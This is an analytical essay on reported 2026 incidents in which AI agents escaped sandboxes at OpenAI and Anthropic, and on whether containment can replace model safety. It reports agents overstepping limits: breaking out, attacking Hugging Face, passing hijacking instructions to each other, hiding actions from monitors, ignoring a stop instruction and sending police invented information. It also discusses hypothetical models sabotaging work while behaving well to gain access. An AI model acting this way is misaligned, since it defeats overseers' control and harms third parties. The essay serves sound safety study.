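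Persistence helps an agent finish hard but legitimate work, so developers train for it. The internal research model behind most of the attack had been trained this way. During one of its training runs, it tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on, and OpenAI found cases in which it was rewarded for this. The model had also trained while the earlier holes in the package service were open. A weak boundary in training can therefore raise both s and a, the chance that a failing agent tries to leave. Repairing the holes afterwards doesn't remove what the model has learned, and these agents escaped again two days after OpenAI rebuilt the service.

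OpenAI had switched off several safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The agents ran without the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products, the products' system prompts, or the second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the harness and system prompt from Codex, which don't strengthen the boundary, cut the rate at which agents attacked systems outside the test to less than 1 percent of its previous level. But if that reduction applied directly to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and one might have been enough to show the others how.

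OpenAI then changed both the boundary and its monitoring. It required a microVM for every workload in that research environment and removed its package service. High-risk code now has two independent layers of network limits. Monitors read the model's written reasoning and its actions, and severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It also locked away the internal model and began training other models more heavily against unauthorized access.

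### The September escape and the end of the pause

These upgrades, made after July, did not prevent another escape, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On 20 September, a research model in training was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from clues, using only its search tool. When the tool didn't help, the model got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service and asked a public chatbot questions, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI blamed a configuration error this time, and the task had nothing to do with hacking.

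Detection was much faster than in July. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours after the escape. A delay that long could matter, because at Hugging Face, agents had gone from running code on one machine to administrative control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

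OpenAI has also replayed the July incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the replay tested the monitors on behaviour that OpenAI had already studied closely. It also didn't test whether anyone would have stopped the agents in time, which was the harder part in September.

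OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It doesn't plan to resume training the model that escaped. The others now train without live internet access and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, practise searching and browsing on a stored collection of web pages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gives offline training as its policy and says that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

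### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Three of Anthropic's four earlier incidents happened in misconfigured test environments, and the fourth in a UK AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access. All four came from hacking tests with the models' safeguards against hacking turned off. The company then widened its review beyond such tests and, in a report on 9 October, disclosed further cases in which Claude models had misused access to live websites. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes several. Claude Mythos Preview ran its own commands on a university's server after a scientific tool there returned an error. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an online form despite being told to stop before submitting it. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented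 information. The tip ended up in a spam folder or something like it and went no further.

Submitting a form takes no hacking skill, and a model much weaker than Mythos can do it. The environment allowed the agent to reach the website, so the instruction was the only barrier. These cases are therefore better evidence of how agents use their access than of how strong sandboxes are.

Anthropic judged that the new cases had minimal real-world impact. It restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also moved some public evaluations offline or ended them, and began to repair or remove training tasks that reward a model for getting around restrictions. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking tools stopped every reported case, but those tests can't show how well the tools will work on future cases.

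OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detail, but other companies have the problem too. Engadget includes Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving models, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Poor configuration or too much software

Some security specialists attribute these incidents mainly to bad practice. Rosenquist (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, doubts that AI companies understand cybersecurity well enough to manage the risk, however good they are at building models. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, the incidents are weak evidence of what a well-built sandbox can do.

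Much of the evidence fits this view. Configuration errors opened the boundary in September and in three of Anthropic's cases. In July, OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, let the test continue after an alert, and resumed testing before it understood what the agents had been doing. During the same attack, the agents took over a customer's container at Modal, which rents out computing power, but Modal confirmed that they had not compromised its platform. This is limited evidence of how strong Modal's isolation is, because the agents were using the container as a base for attacking Hugging Face and may have had no reason to go further.

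The opposing view is that good configuration isn't enough because an ordinary virtual machine gives a capable agent too much software to attack. Trail of Bits argues that even harmless-looking features add to what an agent can attack. OpenAI's work after the September escape supports this argument better than the July attack does, because by then the company knew exactly what it was defending against. It cut most connections to its training environment, keeping a few for measurements, logging and authentication, and then had its own agents look for ways out. They found that almost every remaining service had weaknesses that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

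OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents also escaped from hardened virtual machines and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. One hidden channel used shared hardware. Guillotine's separate processor cores are meant to prevent this kind of leak.

OpenAI gave these agents code and configuration details, a great deal of computing power and the explicit goal of getting out, all of which an ordinary agent would lack. It says they found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while evading its monitors. But the weaknesses included both unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services, so neither side of the dispute can explain all of them.

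Sound configuration might have prevented any single incident, but it is hard to maintain. Engineers change a large computer system all the time, and two harmless changes can together open a hole. Hundreds of agents can search constantly for such a hole, which a human attacker might not find for months. After July, OpenAI had every reason to configure its environment carefully, but it still made the mistake that let a model out in September. Removing software and connections is therefore safer than trying to configure all of them correctly, though OpenAI's remaining services show how hard it is to remove the last few.

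### When defenders use the same models

Defenders can also use a more capable model to look for flaws. OpenAI wrote in August that it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that safeguards improve along with capabilities. Whether this works depends on whether defenders find each flaw first.

Suppose an agent and the defenders are searching for the same flaw. The agent finds it at an average rate of A per day and the defenders at a rate of D, and the defenders repair it immediately. If both rates stay constant, the chance that the agent gets there first is

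A / (A + D)

If the defenders search nine times as fast as the agent, the agent has a 10 percent chance of finding a given flaw first. This chance stays the same if a better model speeds up both searches tenfold. With 20 such flaws, the agent has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one first, assuming the searches are independent. The defenders would have to search 999 times as fast as the agent to reduce that to about 2 percent.

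Defenders can get that far ahead by starting before the agent arrives, giving their own models the source code, and using more computing power for the search. OpenAI did all of this before it resumed training in October, and its agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. One flaw, in a widely used data-compression tool, could have let attackers run code on other people's systems. After OpenAI reported it, the tool's maintainers released updated versions.

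That flaw also shows that finding a problem doesn't remove it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the maintainers had fixed the root cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk. But they hadn't released a new version, so the fix didn't reach the systems that used the tool.

There is less independent evidence. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affect its product safeguards, but the two organizations have not verified the fixes. They did their review earlier in the year, so it doesn't measure how well the October defences work. In November, OpenAI announced another round of testing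 in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will use its models to attack its defences.

So far, the evidence shows that models can find flaws for defenders, but not how many they miss. Developers of the most capable models test a new model's sandbox with the models they already have, but the new one may become better at finding flaws than any of them. An operator who runs an older or weaker agent can first test the sandbox with stronger models that are already available.

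### What the reported incidents can't show

Most of the serious incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, in which developers had reduced the safeguards and asked the models to break into things. They don't show how often an agent in an ordinary product would try to leave its sandbox. Incidents outside these tests, such as the September escape, are more useful for judging that. OpenAI also found that an agent with a spreadsheet task had tried and failed to reach the internet in May. The agent couldn't open the files that the task referred to, and it looked for a way around the restriction.

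Few failed escape attempts become public, because developers have little reason to announce that an agent stayed inside. Ten escapes in 1,000 runs would be a far higher rate than ten in 10 million. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but that figure doesn't show how many agents tried to escape, how many the boundary stopped, or how many never tried.

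Some escapes may also have gone unnoticed. The alert that exposed the July attack came from agents' activity in OpenAI's own network, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had also found traces leading to OpenAI, so the connection might have been discovered anyway, but probably later.

Outside investigators can fill only some of these gaps. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Redwood Research and METR, covers activity between 26 June and 13 July. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and depended on the records the company gave them. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and before this report came out, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.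 To calculate escape rates from those logs, the companies would also have to count the attempts their sandboxes blocked and the runs in which nothing happened.

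## Whether environment controls can replace model safety

No developer has published counts of blocked attempts and uneventful runs, which would show how well containment works in ordinary use. People choosing between stronger containment and a safer model therefore rely partly on argument. Some want engineers to build containment first and then work on the model's behavior. Others think that containment is enough for narrow jobs, that it is only a temporary measure, or that neither approach is enough without the other. Much of the disagreement comes from writers having different agents in mind, ranging from a program that converts spreadsheets to a machine more intelligent than the people controlling it.

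### Building the boundary first

Microsoft's engineers sum up their approach as "the environment is the policy". They assume that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, by mistake or because an attacker has deceived it. Once a command reaches the operating system, it has the same effect whether the model came up with it or an attacker planted it.

One argument for environment controls compares agents with human staff. A company gives an administrator limited accounts and temporary permissions, reviews changes and keeps records, rather than handing over every server in return for a promise to be careful. It relies first on the administrator's judgement, but never on that alone. An agent needs such limits even more, because it may call hundreds of tools during one incident and change its plan between any two calls. Someone who approves only the plan therefore has no control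 over what the agent does afterwards.

Moon and Varshney want agents to have fail-safes like those used in machinery. If a nuclear reactor loses active control, gravity pulls its control rods into place, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of why the pressure rose. They favour this approach for agents because the failures that worry them most have to cross a boundary. These include theft of model weights, an irreversible payment, a wrecked database and tampering with the software that monitors the agent. They doubt that training can give the same assurance, citing experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove hidden harmful behaviour that researchers had deliberately given to models.

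The comparison with a steam valve makes containment look more reliable than it is, because an AI agent, unlike steam, may search for a way around its controls. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into containment than into supervising what its agents do, yet many of its most surprising security failures were in containment. It also accepts that a suitable boundary isn't always available. In those cases it relies on measures in the model to compensate, which is the purpose of Claude Code's auto mode.

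### Narrow jobs with narrow access

Relying on containment alone is easiest to justify when the job is small. Willison has been looking for a sandbox to run code for tasks such as converting data between formats. He wants it to limit memory and processor time, block network connections and allow access only to designated files. If the sandbox works, the worst outcomes are a wrong result, some wasted computing and damage to those files. As long as somebody checks the result, the operator hardly needs to know whether the model that wrote the code is trustworthy.

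OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that organizes photographs. The agent could have permission to change files in the picture folder but no network connection, so it couldn't upload them. A user with a backup of the folder could reverse almost anything the agent did.

Few valuable jobs are this narrow. A system that plays Go needs to know only the rules of the game, but one that looks for new medicines needs to know chemistry and biology, and one that negotiates contracts has to understand people. Companies that give their agents more information and access will often get more work out of them, so their competitors have a reason to loosen the limits on their own agents.

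A permission may also allow more than it appears to. Willison asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to test a new sandbox tool. The cloud environment where Claude was working couldn't run the tool, so Claude made a temporary addition to the project that ran the tests on GitHub's computers. Willison called this creative. Claude's permission to edit the project had also let it use another company's computers.

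*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* proposes confining even a superintelligence. It argues that engineers could prove such a box safe, whereas a proof about a superintelligence's objectives would be extremely hard or even impossible. One reader replied that a proof shouldn't be a goal in itself, especially if it depends on the system running only encrypted code and never communicating with the outside world. Such a box is safe largely because nobody receives its answers, which can mislead anyone who reads them.

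### Buying time

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered capability control temporary at best. Unless people meant to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, they would eventually have to give it acceptable goals. Until then, it might escape or people might release it.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* applies this pessimism to a proposal from RAND, an American research organization. RAND suggested that many existing safeguards might keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent agent. The essay objects to each of RAND's main examples:

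- The Stuxnet worm has already defeated an air gap, in which a machine has no connection to outside networks.
- A system could manipulate people into letting it past a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.
- Manipulation could defeat cryptography too, since people hold the keys.
- A cap on bandwidth may not help if the system needs to send very little.

These objections show that each safeguard can fail, but not that all of them would fail together. Stuxnet's makers were also outside the air gap and could prepare freely, while a confined system has to start from whatever its operators let it reach. According to the essay itself, containment would be a great advantage if it can work, because it would protect against many attacks that might otherwise have no solution.

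The recent escapes give this position some support, though observers disagree about what they show. The security tester whom Schneier quotes wants sandboxing reassessed for capable agents in general. The head of Coder, writing in TechRadar, thinks the July incident at OpenAI would have unfolded very differently in a properly configured sandbox. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison, believes that even a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have managed that kind of escape with the right hacking harness. If so, the boundary was weak, and the incident is poor evidence that models can now escape strong ones.

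Even if a capable AI system doesn't manipulate anyone, people seem likely to release it because they want to use it. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, it expected that models with similar abilities would become suitable for wider release as defenders strengthened critical systems and safeguards matured. The delay helps only if someone uses it to make those improvements.

One use for the time is to work on the model itself. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* draws on the work of AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and proposes a secure procedure for aligning a system through training. It assumes that developers may not know whether their training is working, and that the system's abilities may suddenly increase. Confining the system would let developers make mistakes at lower risk, but it wouldn't show them when the training had succeeded, which is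 the hard part if the system can behave well in order to get out.

### Why OpenAI keeps both layers

OpenAI's sandbox for its coding agent, Codex, shows why an agent in a useful sandbox still needs safety training. By default, the commands Codex runs have no network access. They can change files in the project, except in certain configuration folders, and can read most files on the computer. OpenAI allows this broad read access because build tools depend on files in many parts of the computer, but it may also let the agent read passwords and other secrets.

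OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could still cause harm within these limits. For example, it could plant harmful code in a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore uses the sandbox to limit what commands can reach and relies on training to help the model use that access as the user intended.

This is closer to Anthropic's position than it sounds from the slogans, because Anthropic also wants overlapping defences. The two positions lead to different decisions when time or money is short. An operator who puts the boundary first will delay a product until the sandbox is ready, while one who sees the layers as equals might accept a weaker sandbox if the model tests well. James Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that the incidents of July 2026 showed that even leading laboratories can't guarantee aligned behaviour in every situation, which is a reason to be wary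 of accepting a weaker sandbox.

### Green on agents that infect each other

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considered the question after the OpenAI escapes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He presented himself mainly as a referee of other people's arguments. His concern was what agents can do to each other as well as what one agent can do to a computer.

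The instructions that OpenAI's agents left for one another on the package service changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green sees in this the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next. One half is text that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the text onward. These agents were in training, but a worm could spread the same way among people's personal assistants through email, Slack or shared documents. Green notes that OpenAI's own researchers have found that models will pass on self-copying instructions, although nobody had yet seen such a worm in the wild.

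Every sandbox could work as designed while the worm spread, because each agent would only be reading and sending messages that it was supposed to read and send. Whether the worm spreads depends on

R = k · q

where k is the number of other agents that a hijacked agent contacts, and q is the chance that a recipient falls for the message and passes it on. The worm grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose that each agent contacts 50 others and 5 percent of them succumb. Then R is 2.5, and one hijacked agent leads to about 98 new ones in the fifth round. Better training that reduces q to 1 percent brings R down to 0.5. An environment that limits each agent to ten contacts has the same effect with the old model.

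In this example, either layer can stop the worm. But a limit on contacts has to be in place wherever the agents run, and no single operator controls assistants that belong to different people. Training is less reliable if most of the assistants use the same model, because text that fools one will probably fool many others.

An earlier Hacker News comment on *Living Dangerously with Claude* raises a separate problem. The commenter uses the name matthewdgreen, which is also the name of Green's blog account. He supposes that an attacker has completely subverted a coding agent and that its owner publishes the agent's code with little review. He writes that sandboxing the agent would then hardly seem sufficient. Another user replied that this was beside the point, because the article was about letting an agent run without permission prompts. Both can be right, because the sandbox was never meant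 to protect the people who later run the code.

### A contained model that works against its users

Even a perfect boundary would not prevent every harm from an unsafe model. Suppose a model pursued a result that would harm its users, but could reach only what its operator had listed. It couldn't steal other files or attack other computers, but it could still ruin the files it had, give false answers and hide flaws in its code. It could also behave well for months to win wider access. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their proof, and NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance treats inaccurate or manipulated output as the user's responsibility.

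How useful such a model would be for a job depends on how easily people could check its work. The examples below are judgements about hypothetical jobs.

| Job | Available check | What a hostile model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem in a formal language | Software that verifies each step | Withhold a proof it could have found |
| Make an existing program faster | Tests and comparison with the old version | Hide a flaw in a case nobody tests |
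| Suggest a compound for a new medicine | Laboratory work, then years of trials | Waste the time and money, or suggest something with a delayed harm |
| Advise a government during a crisis | Other advisers, if there is time | Mislead it at the decisive moment |

Trust in the model hardly matters for the theorem, and the sandbox makes little difference in the crisis. Averages are a poor guide to the jobs in between, because a careless model makes mistakes roughly at random, while a hostile one could save its sabotage for the most important result.

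Better controls can cover more of what an agent does inside its sandbox. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox from the cloud company AWS that takes an agent's earlier actions into account. Shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic each go through a checkpoint, and all the checkpoints add to one shared record. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent has read customer data, whichever tool it used. Other rules could let the agent publish code only after the code passes its tests, or stop the agent from paying out more than $100 a day.

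These rules still don't check whether the work is honest. If the agent writes its own tests, it can write tests that miss its sabotage. Files that the operator grants directly don't go through the checkpoints or into the record, so reading customer data that way won't trigger a rule about it. Marc Brooker of AWS also acknowledges that the design has more code to trust than a simpler sandbox, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the rules. The rules can be hard to read and write, and Brooker recommends frontier coding agents for the job. An operator who takes this advice without checking the rules makes the boundary depend on a model again.

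### A well-meaning model with unlimited access

The reverse test is to imagine a model that sincerely tries to do what its users want and has no limits on its access. Its mistakes would come from missing information, which its good intentions wouldn't supply.

Anthropic's early incidents come close to this. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic says it had wrongly told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. When Claude found real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise and broke into them. It attacked one organization because its name happened to match a fictional one in the test. In another case, Claude published a harmful package in a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before automated scanners had it removed.

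Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found these three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate comes from hacking tests and doesn't apply to ordinary work. The incidents show how a false belief can turn an assigned exercise into a real attack, but they don't prove that Claude's intentions were good.

A model can also do damage while trying to be careful. Microsoft's agent saved a customer's password with a warning never to use it, and also quoted the password in an investigation summary. That left copies in two places where nobody would think to look when replacing the password.

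Deception can also lead a well-meaning model to cause harm. In Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee, a more cautious model might have asked what the outside address was for. An ideally cautious one might also decline access it didn't need, which amounts to asking for a sandbox. Developers would still have to know the model was this cautious before they gave it the access.

### How the layers affect each other

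The effects of environment controls and model safety don't simply add up, because a change in one can alter the other. In Strands Box, for example, an agent that exceeds its limit on Slack messages receives an error naming the rule, which gives it a reason to wait rather than look for a workaround. Microsoft's agent looked for a workaround when its credential expired. Clear refusals may lead to fewer workarounds, but AWS hasn't reported a test of this.

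A model's training can help it respect a boundary only if the model has accurate information about where the boundary is, so what people tell it also matters. The description and rules tested in Siren made models reach outside the boundary less often, whereas Anthropic's false statement about internet access led Claude to treat real targets as fictional.

Model-level checks can also interfere with recovery from an attack. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, works 80 percent of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected that harmful software was running and tried to stop it, but auto mode, which had let the software start, blocked the command. Willison agrees with Rehberger that an unattended coding agent still needs a sandbox.

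A secure environment may lead people to supervise an agent less. Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action. This saves people work, but if the container has a flaw, fewer people will be watching when the agent finds it. Anthropic warns of a similar problem between agents. A separate agent can read untrusted pages and return only the facts, but the main agent may then trust the result more because it came from another agent. An attacker who influences the agent reading the pages would benefit from that trust.

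Better security might even lead developers to spend less time on alignment. After OpenAI announced its pause in September, deepy observed in *deepy's shortform* that the company seemed to be waiting for better security and not for a stronger case that its models were aligned. Deepy feared that improved security could therefore increase the risk of a catastrophe in the short term. OpenAI did resume training after cutting off live internet access, which fits deepy's observation. But it had also begun to train models more heavily against unauthorized access, and nobody has measured how these changes affected the risk of a catastrophe.

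| Interaction | What people have measured or observed | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A leaky training environment rewards crossing boundaries | OpenAI saw probing increase during one training run and found some rewarded cases | How much of the later behaviour this caused |
| A trusted boundary invites wider autonomy | Claude Code asked for permission far less often with a sandbox | Whether total harm rises or falls |
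| Isolation reduces visibility | Companies' security software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine | How many escape attempts staff miss |
| A clear boundary changes behaviour | Rules and a description made reaching outside much rarer in Siren | Whether the effect is as large in real work |
| A classifier obstructs recovery | Auto mode blocked a clean-up in a few of Rehberger's runs | How often this happens elsewhere |
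| Better security shortens a pause | OpenAI resumed after tightening its environment | Whether this leaves models less safe |

### Who has to act

A developer trains a model once and every customer gets that model, but each organization that runs an agent has to set up its own containment. If 1,000 companies use the same model and 5 percent of them leave the sandbox off, 50 companies run it without containment, while better training reaches all 1,000. A flaw in the training also reaches all of them at once, whereas one company's configuration mistake usually affects only that company.

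A company that has chosen a sandbox may still be running agents without one. GitLab, a software development platform, runs its agents' jobs in a sandbox only if the required software is present and the job has the right privileges. Otherwise, by default, the job runs without the sandbox and logs a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make such jobs fail instead. GitLab cautions that this doesn't guarantee isolation if a project supplies its own software image, because the check for the required software may then be run on a program that the project controls.

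Suppliers could take over some of this work. TechRadar's *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* describes a platform with a software boundary called OpenShell and a watchdog called Sentry that runs on separate hardware. Nvidia argues that safety shouldn't rest only on safeguards built into models and applications, and it claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Over 100 customers, including Anthropic and Microsoft, use Nvidia's safeguards. Nvidia sells the hardware, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Fast quarantine helps only if something detects the misbehaviour in time.

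Mickens considers getting companies to use the mechanisms that researchers propose a central problem. He favours regulation but thinks it will be hard to design, because society hasn't agreed how much speed to give up for safety. Training also raises the question of who decides what counts as aligned behaviour, since people in the United States, China, India and Brazil might define it differently. A rule that an agent may read only one folder avoids most of that dispute, though somebody still has to decide what the agent may do with the folder's contents.

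### When the weights are open

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Users can leave out the developer's system prompt and classifiers. The safety training comes with the download, but users can weaken or remove a model's refusals by training it further. Safety training therefore protects much better against honest users' accidents than against someone who wants a harmful model.

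Containment has the same gap, because only the computers and services that person attacks can limit him. If Ptacek is right about what a 2025 model could do, keeping only the newest weights secret would not prevent escapes of the kind seen in July. His claim is an expert's opinion, and he hadn't run the experiment.

Open weights can make containment easier for a careful operator, because a downloaded model can run on a machine with no network, while a hosted model needs a connection to its developer's servers. Willison has released tools that run an agent's code in a sandbox while the agent stays outside. One aim was to let people try local models without worrying that a mistake or an injected instruction would damage their computers. The tools also work with Claude Code and Codex, so an operator can switch models and keep the same sandbox.

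### Making a case for both layers

Engineers in dangerous industries often write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an agent, the argument would need separate evidence about the environment and the model. Microsoft's engineers suggest five questions that would form a good start on the environment:

1. Can the agent inspect, change or bypass the software that supplies its tools, identity, rules and credentials?
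2. Can it produce the same effect by another route that the control doesn't cover?
3. How can sensitive data enter the agent's environment or leave the system?
4. For each action with serious consequences, can the operator identify who asked for it, what it affected, what evidence supported it and whose authority it used?
5. If the evidence is missing, out of date or unclear, does the action reliably wait for a person?

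None of these shows how often the model tries to do something harmful. For that part of the case, the operator has to test the particular model, and repeat the tests after installing a new one. To find bad advice and hidden flaws in the agent's work, the operator needs a third kind of evidence, from people who check that work.

Such an argument is hard for outsiders to judge if they can't see the details. Mickens understands why OpenAI might not want to describe its sandbox in detail, since attackers could use the description. But he points to the old security principle that more people looking at a system will find more of its problems. He also notes that the public can't fully verify the companies' accounts of the July incidents or tell how many similar ones came before.
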